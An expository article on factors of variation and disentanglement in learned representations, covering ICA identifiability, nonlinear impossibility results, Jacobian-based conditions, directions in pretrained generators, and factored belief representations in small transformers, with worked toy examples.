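# Studying factors of variation in pretrained models without a generative model

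## What are factors of variation, and what does it mean for a representation to separate them?

A factor of variation is a property that differs between data points and can change while other properties stay fixed. Photographs of a coffee mug differ in the mug's pose, its colour and the lighting, and a photographer can change any one of these without changing the others. The image file stores colour values for each pixel rather than a separate number for each factor, and turning the mug or brightening the lamp changes thousands of those values at once.

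Representation learning studies functions that turn raw data of this kind into vectors (lists of numbers) that later computations can use more easily. Researchers loosely call such a representation disentangled when each factor has its own component or group of components. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, described an image as the interaction of light sources, object shapes and surface materials, and pointed out that shadows can suggest edges where no object ends. They also distinguished disentangling from invariance. A network that is insensitive to lighting discards information about it, whereas a disentangled representation keeps that information separate from the other factors. They made this distinction because it is hard to know in advance which properties a later task will need.

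Researchers often test methods on artificial images because they know the factors in them. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes Shape3D, a frequently used dataset of images showing an object in a room. Six factors vary across the images: the object's size, shape and colour, the wall colour, the floor colour, and the viewing angle.

### A photograph with two pixels

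The remaining concepts are easiest to see in a photograph with only two pixels. One pixel, x₁, shows the mug, and the other, x₂, shows a white wall behind it. Pose is fixed, and the two factors that vary are the lamp's brightness ℓ and the fraction r of the light that the mug's paint reflects. If the wall reflects all the light, then x₁ = ℓr and x₂ = ℓ. Each photograph is a point (x₁, x₂) in a plane.

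A decoder is a function from factors to data, here f(ℓ, r) = (ℓr, ℓ). An encoder maps a data point to a vector, called its embedding. In this toy world, a good encoder is h(x₁, x₂) = (x₂, x₁/x₂), which recovers the lamp ℓ and the paint r exactly. A real encoder is usually a neural network that passes an image or a text through many layers, and we have no simple formula for what it computes. The vectors its layers produce are called activations.

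A probability density describes how concentrated the data are around each point. Suppose the lamp takes every brightness between 1 and 2 equally often, and the paint takes every value between 0.2 and 0.8 equally often, independently of the lamp. The photographs evenly fill a rectangle when plotted by lamp brightness and paint value. They fill a fan shape when plotted by wall and mug pixel values, because the mug pixel ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 when the wall pixel is 1, and from 0.4 to 1.6 when the wall pixel is 2.

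The Jacobian of a map at a point is the matrix of its first derivatives there, and it gives the best linear approximation to the map near that point. Take ℓ = 1.5 and r = 0.5, which gives the photograph (0.75, 1.5). The decoder's Jacobian has two columns, which we can draw as arrows in the pixel plane. The lamp's arrow is (0.5, 1), because brightening the lamp slightly raises the mug pixel half as much as the wall pixel. The paint's arrow is (1.5, 0), because changing the paint doesn't affect the wall pixel. If both factors rise by 0.1, the linear approximation gives a mug pixel of 0.95, while the true value is 0.96. The approximation is good for small changes and gets worse for large ones. An encoder also has a Jacobian, which describes how the embedding changes as the data point changes. We can use it to define the pullback metric, which measures distances between inputs.

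An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks but does not turn. A symmetric matrix that stretches every direction by a positive amount maps a circle to an ellipse whose long and short axes lie along the matrix's eigenvectors. Principal component analysis uses the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how much the coordinates vary together. According to Bengio and colleagues, it is probably the oldest method of extracting features from data. For the two-pixel photographs, the leading eigenvector points about 42 degrees above the mug-pixel axis. At the middle of the data, the lamp's arrow points 63 degrees above that axis and the paint's arrow lies along it. The direction in which the data vary most is therefore a blend of the two factors.

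### Definitions of disentanglement

The definition that matters most in what follows comes from Cunningham (2026), in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*, and its ancestor is independent component analysis, a classical method for unmixing signals. An encoder disentangles a data distribution if the density of its outputs is a product of one-dimensional densities:

p(s₁, …, s_d) = p₁(s₁) · p₂(s₂) · … · p_d(s_d).

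This means that the components of the embedding are statistically independent, so knowing the value of one gives no information about the rest. The encoder h meets this condition because its outputs fill the rectangle evenly, so the lamp reading gives no information about the paint. The raw pixels don't meet it, because a bright wall pixel makes a bright mug pixel more likely.

This definition is convenient because it applies to any encoder and any data without a list of the factors in advance. It is also weaker than it looks, because an encoder with a single output satisfies it trivially, whatever that output means. And if lamp and paint had each followed a standard bell curve, their joint density would have been the same in every direction, so any rotation of the embedding would also have satisfied the definition, including rotations that mix lamp and paint equally.

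The definition is also too strict. Suppose the photographer turns the lamp up whenever the mug is dark. The encoder h still returns both properties exactly, but its outputs are now dependent, so it no longer disentangles the data. To meet the definition, an encoder would have to output something like the lamp's brightness and how unusual the paint is for that brightness, and nobody would call the second quantity colour. Correlations like this are common in natural data and are a main reason other definitions exist.

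Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018) define disentanglement causally in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*. They call the process that produces the data disentangled when its factors do not affect one another, so that changing one does not change the others. The factors may still be correlated through a common cause. In their example, a set of 3D-printed objects, the printers can make certain shapes only in some colours, so shape and colour are correlated although neither affects the other. In a good embedding, the component for shape does not change when someone changes the colour and holds the shape fixed. By this standard, h is good even when the photographer favours bright lamps for dark mugs.

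*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) defines disentanglement in terms of transformations. Its example is an object on a grid that can move horizontally, move vertically or change hue, each without affecting the other two properties. The grid's edges are joined, so an object that leaves on one side returns on the other. A representation is disentangled if it splits into subspaces, one for each kind of change, such that each change affects only its own subspace. In the example, the embedding consists of three circles, and a step to the right rotates the first by a fixed angle and leaves the other two unchanged. Written as ordinary numbers, this embedding has six components, two per circle. When one component of a circle is at its maximum, the other must be zero, so the six components cannot be independent even though the embedding is disentangled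 under this definition.

Under the symmetry definition, an object's rotations about three axes do not count as three separate factors. Reversing the order of two quarter turns about different axes leaves the object in a different orientation, so the rotations do not split into three independent sets of changes. Higgins and colleagues conclude that they belong in one shared subspace. Whether a representation is disentangled also depends on how one divides the changes into factors. An embedding with one subspace for colour and one for position is disentangled if position counts as a single factor, but entangled if horizontal and vertical position count as two.

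More recent definitions do not use the distribution of the factors. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, define factors by how they act on the observations. In the simplest version, each factor controls its own set of pixels, with no overlap. The mug photograph does not meet this condition because the lamp alters both pixels. Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, use a geometric condition instead, requiring the columns of the decoder's Jacobian to be at right angles almost everywhere. The lamp and paint arrows are not at right angles, so the toy decoder is geometrically entangled even when the two factors are independent. Conversely, an encoder that returns the two pixels unchanged has coordinate lines at right angles, but its outputs are dependent.

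Researchers have not settled on a single definition of disentanglement. Higgins and colleagues complained in 2018 that the field agreed on little, including whether a factor should have one dimension or several, and in 2026 Cunningham still writes that there is no universal notion. The choice of definition matters because it determines whether the toy encoder passes, and each score reflects its designer's assumptions. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), a study of such scores, found that when one factor is partly a function of another, the scores do not separate disentanglement from the predictability of the factors.

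### Generative latents and embeddings

Several of these definitions assume a decoder, which is part of a generative model. A generative latent is a variable in such a model, which describes how data arise. The model first draws the latent from a stated distribution, the prior, and a decoder then turns it into a data point. The variational autoencoder (VAE), a common example, usually has a standard bell-shaped prior in every dimension. It trains the decoder together with an encoder that estimates which latents could have produced a given image.

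An embedding is the vector an encoder outputs, and it doesn't require a model of how the data was generated. For example, we can run an encoder trained to match photographs with their captions on a million photographs and see how the embeddings are distributed, but nobody assumed that distribution beforehand, and there is usually no decoder that turns an embedding back into its photograph. In a VAE, the encoder's output is both an embedding and an estimate of a latent, which may be why people often use the two words interchangeably. Bengio and colleagues had already raised this distinction in 2012, when they asked whether a network's hidden units are random variables in a probabilistic model or steps in a computation.

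Language models are the awkward case because they do generate text. Such a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. A sampling program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In this standard setup, only the choice of token is random, and the activations are computed deterministically from the preceding text. No step draws an activation vector from a prior and decodes it into the text that the vector represents. The last layer is similar to a decoder in that it converts an activation into probabilities, but these are probabilities for the next token, not a reconstruction of the input text.

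A language model is a generative model of text, but its activations are not generative latents. When looking for factors, it makes sense to treat the model as an encoder that takes in text and outputs activations. Definitions based on the density of the encoder's outputs still apply in principle. One can run the model over a large body of text, collect the activations and check whether properties such as tense vary independently in them. Words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts, so an analysis that relies on derivatives has to start from the token embeddings.

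### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

Three tools recur in work on trained networks, and none of them requires a generative model of the data.

A linear probe tests whether a property is easy to recover from an embedding or activation. Researchers collect vectors with known labels, such as those for sentences in the past or present tense, and fit a weighted sum of the components that predicts the label. Success shows that the information is present in a simple form, but not that the network uses it or that moving along the fitted direction changes only the tense. Higgins and colleagues note that some disentanglement scores penalise a representation whose factors a linear function cannot recover, though their own general definition does not require linearity.

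A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a model's activations as sums of directions from a long list, using only a few of them for any one input. Its decoder outputs activations rather than text or images, so it is not a generative model of the data. Researchers then inspect the inputs that use a given direction and try to name what those inputs have in common. Cunningham cautions that the resulting directions are not always isolated factors of variation.

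Steering is an intervention that adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the model's activations while it runs, to see how the output changes. If adding a direction found by a tense probe turns present-tense sentences into past-tense ones, that is better evidence than the probe alone. However, adding the direction may also change the style or subject, so researchers have to check for those changes.

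Someone who has fitted a VAE can argue from the model's assumptions that its latents are factors of variation, though the argument may fail if those assumptions are wrong. With an ordinary encoder, we have no such assumptions, only the encoder itself, a collection of data, and perhaps some encouraging results from probes and steering. Can we read its embeddings as factors of variation, and on what grounds?

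## Why did the theory ask for an invertible generative model?

The classical way to justify reading a vector as factors of variation is to assume a model of how the data arose, then prove that only one set of latents fits the data. Statisticians call a model identifiable when two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the example of a simulated coin. A program draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if the number is zero or more. The share of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so we can't learn μ and σ separately, however many tosses we record and whatever estimator we use.

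Latents raise the same problem. Suppose the lamp and the paint explain the two-pixel photographs perfectly, but two blends of them explain the photographs just as well. Then we can't justify calling one component "lamp" from the photographs alone. Much of the theory of disentanglement is about finding assumptions that rule out the blends, and nearly all of it starts from an invertible decoder.

### Linear mixtures

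Independent component analysis (ICA) grew out of problems like this one: two people talk at once, two microphones each record a weighted sum of their voices, and we want the separate voices without knowing the weights. The model is

x = Js,

where x holds the recordings, s holds the statistically independent sources (the voices) and J is an invertible matrix of weights. Comon defined the method in *Independent component analysis, A new concept?* (1994) as a search for the linear transformation that makes the components as independent as possible. He also proved that the data determine J, up to the order and scale of the sources, if at most one source is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve. Order and scale are beyond anyone's reach, because a voice twice as loud with weights half as large gives the same recordings, and the numbering of the speakers is arbitrary. Wang and Seigal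 (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, point out that the classical result also needs at least as many recordings as sources.

Suppose the columns of J are (2, 1) and (1, 2), so that x₁ = 2s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁ + 2s₂. If each voice takes every value between −1 and 1 equally often, the sources fill a square, and the recordings fill a parallelogram with corners (3, 3), (1, −1), (−3, −3) and (−1, 1). Its sides are parallel to (2, 1) and (1, 2), so a plot of enough recordings shows the directions of the columns of J.

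Now let both voices follow a standard bell curve. As with the bell-curved lamp and paint earlier, their joint density, proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), is the same in every direction. Turn the axes by 45 degrees by defining u₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and u₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2. These are again two independent standard bell curves, and we can write the recordings in terms of them:

x₁ = (3u₁ − u₂)/√2 and x₂ = (3u₁ + u₂)/√2.

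Under either description, each recording has variance 5 and the two have covariance 4. These numbers fully determine a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, so both descriptions fit the recordings equally well, although they disagree about who said what. Any other angle would fit equally well too. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti describe the difficulty as a shortage of equations, because the covariance matrix for two recordings supplies three numbers while J has four entries. Unequal variances don't help, because the scale of each source can be chosen freely anyway.

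A single Gaussian source does no harm, and second derivatives show why. If the sources are independent, the log density is a sum of functions of one variable each, so all its mixed second derivatives are zero. *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* builds a short proof of the linear result on this fact. We can always rescale and decorrelate the recordings first, which leaves only a rotation to find. Write a(s₁) and b(s₂) for the second derivatives of the two log densities. If someone proposes axes that are off by an angle θ, the mixed second derivative along those axes is

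(b − a) · sin θ · cos θ.

For a wrong angle, one that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees, this vanishes everywhere only if a and b equal the same constant, which means that both sources are Gaussian with the same variance. If even one source is non-Gaussian, a or b varies from place to place, which reveals the wrong rotation. This argument needs smooth densities, but for the evenly filled square, the sides of the parallelogram reveal the wrong rotation instead. We use the mixed second derivatives again when we define factors around a single data point.

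### Nonlinear mixtures

The two-pixel photograph is not a linear mixture, because the lamp's brightness ℓ multiplies the paint's reflectance r. Taking logarithms makes it linear, with log x₁ = log ℓ + log r and log x₂ = log ℓ, and linear ICA would then recover both factors. But we know to take logarithms only because we wrote the decoder. Nobody has such a formula for real photographs, so the natural next step was nonlinear ICA, x = f(s), where f can be any smooth invertible function.

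Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that without limits on the mixing function there are always infinitely many solutions, and that they differ by more than order and scale. We can construct some of them using the Gaussian example. Because f may be nonlinear, we can stretch and squeeze each source separately until it follows a standard bell curve, and the reshaped sources are still independent. Rotating them by any angle then gives a new set of independent latents with its own invertible decoder, and all of these models produce the same data. The sources' non-Gaussian shape, which solved the problem in the linear case, therefore doesn't help here.

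*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) recounts another construction, which is more unsettling. Keep one observed variable, x₁, as the first latent. For the second, take the rank of x₂ among all data points that have the same x₁:

g(x₁, x₂) = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ given X₁ = x₁).

These ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every value of x₁, so g is independent of x₁. The pair (x₁, g) also determines the data point, so the map is invertible. With more variables, we rank the third given the first two, and so on. So if independence is the only requirement, any observed variable counts as an independent component.

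In the photographs, the result depends on which pixel we start from. If we keep the wall pixel, the rank of the mug pixel among photographs with the same wall pixel is the paint value on a new scale, so we recover lamp and paint. If we keep the mug pixel instead, and it lies between 0.4 and 0.8, the wall pixel can take any value from 1 to 2, and its rank among photographs with the same mug pixel is log x₂ / log 2. The photograph (0.75, 1.5) then has latents 0.75 and about 0.58. Raising the second latent while holding the first fixed turns up the lamp and darkens the paint just enough to keep the mug pixel the same. This combined change isn't what we mean by a factor of variation, but the density of the photographs gives us no reason to prefer lamp and paint.

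Disentanglement researchers met the problem again two decades later. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) recall a 2019 proof, by an overlapping team, that no method can learn disentangled representations from independent, unlabelled observations without further assumptions (inductive biases). In the 2019 experiments, results also varied significantly with the training settings and even with the random seed. Variational autoencoders clearly face this problem because, as Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti observe, they tend to start from Gaussian latents of equal variance, which can be rotated without changing their distribution.

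The impossibility results show that a good fit with independent latents is not evidence that a network has learned lamp and paint rather than a blend of the two. Some network may well still learn lamp and paint because of its architecture or the way it was optimised.

### What invertibility provides

Invertibility does little to determine the factors, but according to Cunningham, theorists kept it because interpreting latents as factors depends on it at several points.

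An invertible decoder gives each data point exactly one latent vector. If two settings of lamp and paint produced the same photograph, the photograph would not determine how bright the lamp was.

It also lets us compute the density of the latents from the density of the data, through the change-of-variables formula:

log p_s(s) = log p_x(x) + log |det J(x)|.

Here J is the decoder's Jacobian at the latent vector that produces x, and the absolute value of its determinant measures how much the decoder expands a small region. At lamp 1.5 and paint 0.5, the Jacobian's columns are (0.5, 1) and (1.5, 0), and the determinant has absolute value 1.5. A tiny square of lamp and paint values therefore becomes a parallelogram with 1.5 times the area, which spreads the same photographs over a larger area. The lamp-paint density is 1/0.6, about 1.67, everywhere in its rectangle, so the pixel density at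 this photograph is 1.67/1.5, about 1.11. Conversely, someone who knows the pixel density and a candidate decoder can compute the latent density and check whether it factorises. When many inputs share one embedding, the density of that embedding includes contributions from all of them, and usually no one can list them.

Finally, invertibility makes editing possible. We encode the photograph (0.75, 1.5) as lamp 1.5 and paint 0.5, raise the lamp to 1.8, and decode to get (0.9, 1.8), the same mug under a brighter lamp. We need the decoding step to claim that a component *is* the lamp, because without it we can't say what changes in the photograph when the component changes. A VAE avoids exact inversion, but its answers to all of these questions are approximate.

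### Extra information about the data

One family of repairs keeps the invertible decoder and adds an auxiliary variable observed alongside each data point, such as a class label or the time of a recording. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* and related work assume that the sources are independent once we know this variable's value. Suppose the two Gaussian voices both have variance 1 in the morning, but in the afternoon the first speaker is louder and has variance 4. The 45-degree blends u₁ and u₂ are independent in the morning but have covariance −1.5 in the afternoon. An unmixing now has to produce independent components at both times of day, which rules out the blends.

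With nonlinear mixing, the source distributions have to change with the auxiliary variable in sufficiently varied ways. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) extended the idea to VAEs, which can also estimate the data density and generate new samples.

Locatello and colleagues instead use pairs of images that differ in only some factors, such as two neighbouring frames from a video of a robot arm in which some joint angles have changed and others have not. Their theorem assumes that exactly k factors differ within each pair, that we know k but not which factors differ, that the factors have continuous distributions, and that the generator is smooth and invertible with a smooth inverse. The pairs must also vary enough that every factor has some chance of being the only one unchanged in both of two randomly chosen pairs. Given unlimited data, any model that satisfies these assumptions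 and matches the distribution of pairs has latents that correspond one to one with the true factors, though they may be in a different order and each may be rescaled.

The toy photographs show how a pair rules out a blend. If only the lamp changes, from 1.5 to 1.6, the mug pixel moves from 0.75 to 0.8 and the wall's rank from about 0.58 to 0.68. Both spurious latents change in a pair where exactly one factor should.

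In practice k is unknown and may differ between pairs, so Locatello and colleagues guess which latents two images share by comparing the encoder's estimates for each image, then average the estimates of the shared latents. They trained over 15,000 models on five datasets, including one of real robot images, and found that this kind of supervision reliably produced disentangled representations. Unsupervised methods have done much worse. However, the theorem doesn't cover the guessing step, and they concede that the theorem's assumptions may not hold in practice.

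### Conditions on the decoder's Jacobian

Another family of repairs restricts the decoder rather than adding observations. The idea is as old as the impossibility result: Hyvärinen, in *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, notes that the 1999 journal article with Pajunen also proposed an identifiable version with strong restrictions on the nonlinearity. Later restrictions often concern the columns of the decoder's Jacobian, such as the lamp and paint arrows. Independent mechanism analysis, which Gresele and others proposed in 2021, requires the columns to be at right angles, and requires independent latents as well. Local isometry is stricter and requires

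JᵀJ = C² · I

at every point, where C is one fixed number and I is the identity matrix. The columns are then at right angles and have the same length everywhere, so equal steps in any factor change the data equally.

Even local isometry isn't enough on its own to identify the latents. If we rotate the latents of an isometric decoder, its columns are still at right angles and equally long. Matthes and colleagues note that without statistical assumptions, the condition identifies the latents only up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift). This is real progress because it in effect reduces the problem to linear ICA, but we again need independent sources, at most one of which is Gaussian.

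These conditions are also empirical claims that can be false. In *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026) test local isometry on images of one coloured object against a black background, with hue and size varying independently. Changing the hue alters every pixel of the object, so the resulting distance between images grows in proportion to the object's size s. Changing the size alters only a thin band at the edge, and the resulting distance grows like √s. The ratio between the two distances therefore changes as the object grows, and no fixed choice of units for hue and size can remove the mismatch. Hue and size therefore violate local isometry even though they are statistically independent. On the rendered images, the measured exponent for size was 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5.

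A false condition can also select the wrong latents. In the toy photograph, the arrows for the true factors, lamp and paint, are not at right angles. The arrows for the spurious latents, the mug pixel and the wall's rank, are at right angles where the mug pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.8, because each latent changes one pixel and leaves the other unchanged. In that region, someone who required perpendicular columns would reject the true factors and accept the spurious latents.

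Matthes and colleagues define factors by how they act on the data. Their only assumption about the latents' distribution is that every setting has positive density. They offer a family of criteria, each of which has to hold at every setting of the latents. The table describes these criteria for images.

| Criterion | Requirement | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Type D | No pixel responds to two factors | Shadows, reflections, transparency, partial occlusion |
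| Type M | Neither factor's set of affected pixels contains the other's | An object that is visible only in a reflection |
| Type S | The Jacobian has the fewest nonzero entries when its columns follow the true factors | Possible only when factors share more than half their pixels, if each factor has one dimension |
| Type H₂ | The image is a sum of separate contributions, one per factor | Most occlusion, shadows and reflections |

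Each criterion comes with a condition called irreducibility, which means that a factor can't be split into smaller parts that meet the criterion. Without this condition, a learned representation could split a factor and recombine the parts arbitrarily.

The proofs share a pattern. Take a true generator g and a learned decoder ĝ that both cover the same data. Near any matching pair of latent settings, we can undo g and so obtain a map from learned latents to true ones. Suppose some true factor depended on two learned factors at once. Those learned factors are independent in the sense of the criterion, so they would split the true factor into independent pieces, and irreducibility forbids that. Each true factor must therefore depend on one learned factor only. (Types M and H₂ need some further conditions on the functions.)

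This argument only concerns the neighbourhood of a point, so the generator only has to be locally invertible. It can still produce the same image from inputs that are far apart. For example, a rendering program that accepts any real number as an angle draws the same picture every 360 degrees. We can't recover the number from the picture alone, but if we know the starting angle, we can recover a small change in it from the new picture.

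Matthes and colleagues then prove that, under topological conditions, this local agreement extends to the whole space. The latent space must be simply connected, meaning that it is in one piece and every loop in it can shrink to a point. It must also stay connected when any one factor is held fixed. The true generator must be continuous and must not merge nearby settings. The learned decoder must be a covering map, which roughly means that it wraps its latent space evenly over the data, as the number line wraps around a circle. The proof follows a path from one setting to another through overlapping neighbourhoods. If the pairing of true and learned factors switched along the path, changing one factor in the overlap would have no effect. The generator would then merge nearby settings, which the conditions rule out.

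This removes much of the need for global invertibility and tolerates correlated factors, but its conditions are severe. The toy photograph fails all four criteria, because the lamp affects every pixel that the paint affects and multiplies the paint's effect. Lighting in an ordinary room behaves in much the same way. Type S can hold even when factors share many pixels, but Matthes and colleagues call it intractable to optimise. In experiments on synthetic data, they trained autoencoders with a simpler penalty on outputs that respond to several factors. This worked when the factors shared few outputs, but training got stuck in poor solutions more often as the overlap grew. The theorems also compare one decoder with another, so applying them to a frozen encoder with no decoder takes further work.

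### Encoders that don't fit

Most pretrained encoders aren't invertible because they output fewer numbers than they take in. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers. If an encoder reduces these to 512, then around every image there are at least 11,776 independent directions in which small pixel changes leave the embedding unchanged, to a first approximation. Such an encoder isn't even locally invertible on the space of all images.

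People usually defend invertibility only for real images, which they take to occupy a much thinner set, with perhaps a few dozen dimensions. It may hold there for some encoders and some data, but many encoders also merge inputs on purpose. For our photographs, an encoder that outputs only x₁/x₂ gives a result that depends on the paint but not on the lamp. This is useful for sorting mugs by colour, but no decoder could restore the photograph from it. An encoder trained to give the same output for differently cropped or tinted copies of an image also discards the crop and the tint.

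Some factors have no single continuous global coordinate, even when no information is lost. Hue runs from red through yellow, green, blue and violet back to red, and an object's angle repeats after a full turn. A number that tracked hue continuously would have to return to its starting value after a full trip round the colour wheel, so it would pass some values twice on the way and give two different hues the same number. A single number can avoid this only by jumping somewhere on the wheel. Two numbers, such as the sine and cosine of the angle, avoid the jump but are not independent of each other. Cunningham therefore calls ICA and its nonlinear versions fundamentally misspecified for data with this kind of topology.

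Gupta and colleagues show the effect in trained models. Their method, FactoMap, learns a set of prototype images arranged on a lattice. For each training image, it moves the nearest prototype and that prototype's neighbours on the lattice towards the image, so neighbours come to look alike. When they arranged 40 prototypes in a line and varied only hue, two almost identical reds ended up at opposite ends, 39 steps apart, whereas on a ring the same two reds were one step apart.

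They also trained a β-VAE, a VAE with an adjustable weight on keeping its latents close to the prior, on images that varied in hue and size. Changing the latent most closely associated with hue moved an image along only part of the colour wheel, and which part depended on the starting image. On a scale from 0 to 1, the β-VAE's best single latent scored 0.67 for information about hue, against 0.89 for FactoMap's best coordinate. For size, the β-VAE did better, with 0.87 against 0.78. Its summary scores for disentanglement were close to FactoMap's on one measure and higher on another, so those scores alone don't reflect the problem with hue.

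FactoMap's success is weaker evidence than the β-VAE's failure. Gupta and colleagues used their knowledge of the factors to choose the shape of the lattice, and so far they have treated only two factors at a time. If we didn't know an encoder's factors, we would have to guess which ones wrap round.

Near any one image, though, hue has a good coordinate, because a short arc of a circle is no different from a piece of a line. This makes it possible to define factors around a single data point. But such definitions can miss that a generator produces the same image at two settings of a factor. In another example from Gupta and colleagues, a generator returns to the same image after half a turn of its hue dial and moves through the images at a constant speed. The dial has a clear, nonzero effect at every setting, so no measurement of that effect, however precise, will reveal the repetition.

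## Do models separate factors when they are not trained to?

Only experiments can settle whether networks learn something like lamp and paint despite the impossibility results, and the first encouraging ones used image generators.

### Directions in pretrained generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random vectors into images, against a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. The ordinary GAN training objective has no term that rewards separating factors, but researchers have repeatedly found directions in the generators' latent spaces that mainly change one property of an image, such as the age or hair colour of a face.

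In *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models*, Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021) turned such directions into a representation. Their generator was StyleGAN 2, which passes its random vector through a small network to get a "style vector" and then generates the image from it. They picked ten directions at right angles to each other in the space of style vectors, generated 500,000 images, and trained an encoder to predict each image's coordinates along the ten directions. They could then also run the encoder on real images.

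They compared four ways of choosing the directions without labels. One applies principal component analysis to the style vectors. Their own method, DeepSpectral, computes the Jacobian of a deeper layer at a single style vector and takes the directions that this Jacobian stretches most. They scored the results with the mutual information gap, which is the difference between the amounts of information that the two most informative components carry about a factor, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Shapes3D, the artificial images of an object in a room, DeepSpectral averaged 0.398 and principal component analysis 0.188. On MPI3D, a dataset of robot-arm images, the best method averaged 0.198 and the worst 0.073.

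These numbers are far from one component per factor, but most VAEs trained to disentangle factors did no better. Khrulkov and colleagues called it surprising that some directions matched a single factor almost perfectly, and said this still needed a theoretical explanation.

*Learning Disentangled Representation by Exploiting Pretrained Generative Models* (Ren, Yang et al., 2021) also keeps the generator fixed, but learns the directions and the encoder together. Its method, DisCo, compares changes between images. Steps along the same direction should change the encoder's output similarly, and steps along different directions should change it differently. With StyleGAN 2, DisCo reached a gap of 0.512 on Shapes3D, against 0.434 for the best of the VAEs trained to disentangle. With an ordinary VAE as the generator, it reached 0.331. A flow gave the worst result, 0.150 in a single run, even though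 it has an exact inverse and so best fits the classical theory, which requires invertibility. Ren and colleagues suspect that a flow's factors don't lie along straight lines in its latent space.

Some of DisCo's separation comes from its own training, which penalizes directions that move more than one component of the encoder's output. When Ren and colleagues removed the penalty in a test with one random seed, the gap fell from 0.547 to 0.134. A second score, which allows several components to share a factor, fell only from 0.730 to 0.681. It seems that the generator supplied directions with distinct effects, and the penalty did much to give each one its own component.

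Both studies worked without specially training the generator, but they still needed one to show how moving along a direction changes a picture.

### Hidden factors in a small transformer

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed evidence from a model without generative latents. They trained small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on artificial sequences whose factors they had chosen.

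Five random processes run side by side, each emitting one symbol at every step. Three of the processes have three possible symbols and the other two have four, so there are 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations. Each combination is a single numbered token. The transformer learns to predict the next token from these numbers alone, which don't show that each token stands for five separate symbols.

Each process also has a hidden state that affects what it emits next. The tokens give only partial evidence about that state, so the best possible predictor keeps track of probabilities. For a process with three hidden states, these are three numbers that add up to 1, which leaves two free. Shai and colleagues call this summary the predictive vector. (The two four-symbol processes have a more exotic kind of state, but their predictive vectors also have two free numbers.)

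A network could store this information in two ways. In a smaller case with two processes, each in state A or B, the text so far might make A 70 per cent likely for the first and 40 per cent likely for the second. A joint representation stores the probabilities of all four combinations, which are 0.28, 0.42, 0.12 and 0.18. A factored representation stores only 0.7 and 0.4, in separate subspaces at right angles. When the processes are independent, the joint probabilities are products of the individual ones, so the factored version loses no information. For the five processes in the experiment, the joint representation varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and the factored one in 5 × 2 = 10.

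Shai and colleagues first fitted a linear regression from the activations to each process's predictive vector, and it recovered all five accurately. This doesn't show which of the two representations the model uses, because a linear readout would work just as well on the joint one. In the small example, the 0.7 is the sum of 0.28 and 0.42, which a linear readout can compute.

The number of dimensions the activations occupy can help distinguish a factored representation from a joint one. Shai and colleagues counted the principal components needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance in the activations. They predicted 10 for a factored representation and 135 for a joint one. The full joint representation has 242 dimensions, but the activations would vary only slightly in many of them. The untrained network needed about 100 components and the trained one 11. The main model had only 120 dimensions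 and couldn't have held the full joint representation, but models with 480 dimensions gave similar results.

To test whether the subspaces were at right angles, they held the symbols of four processes fixed and varied the fifth. They subtracted the average activation for each fixed setting and found the principal components of what remained. Before training, the subspaces of different processes overlapped heavily. After training, the overlap between processes had dropped sharply for the first two components of each but not for the later ones, as one would expect if each process uses two dimensions. They also compared dimension counts. The five processes needed a total of 14 dimensions when measured separately, while all the data together needed 12. The two numbers would be equal if the subspaces were exactly at right angles, so the separation is good but approximate.

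The network's token embedding table is already factored, before any further processing. A factored table needs twelve dimensions in total, two for each symbol with three possible values and three for each symbol with four. The trained table had about twelve significant directions.

During training, the activations first shrank to fewer dimensions than a factored representation needs, while the model's predictions kept improving. After about 1,000 steps, the number of dimensions moved towards the number a factored representation needs and then changed little.

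Shai and colleagues also tested factors that depend on each other. In one experiment, the processes formed a chain in which the symbols emitted by earlier processes set the rules for later ones. The tokens reveal those symbols, so a predictor can still update its beliefs about each process separately, and a factored representation still loses no information. The trained network again used about 10 dimensions, and regression again recovered all five predictive vectors. Beliefs about different processes are correlated in this chain, so an embedding made of them would not meet the definition based on independent components, even if each process had its own subspace. It is also harder to test whether the subspaces are at right angles, because nobody can vary one process in a chain without affecting later ones.

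In another experiment, a factored representation does lose information. A random token replaces the true one with probability ε, and nothing marks the replacement. Suppose two processes are each equally likely to be in state A or B, a true token reveals both states, and half of all tokens are random. After a token that indicates A for both, the probability that both are in state A is 62.5 per cent. The probability for each process alone is 75 per cent, and if the two were independent, the probability for both would be only 56.25 per cent. They are correlated because the token is either right about both or uninformative about both, and a network that stores only the separate beliefs can't represent that correlation.

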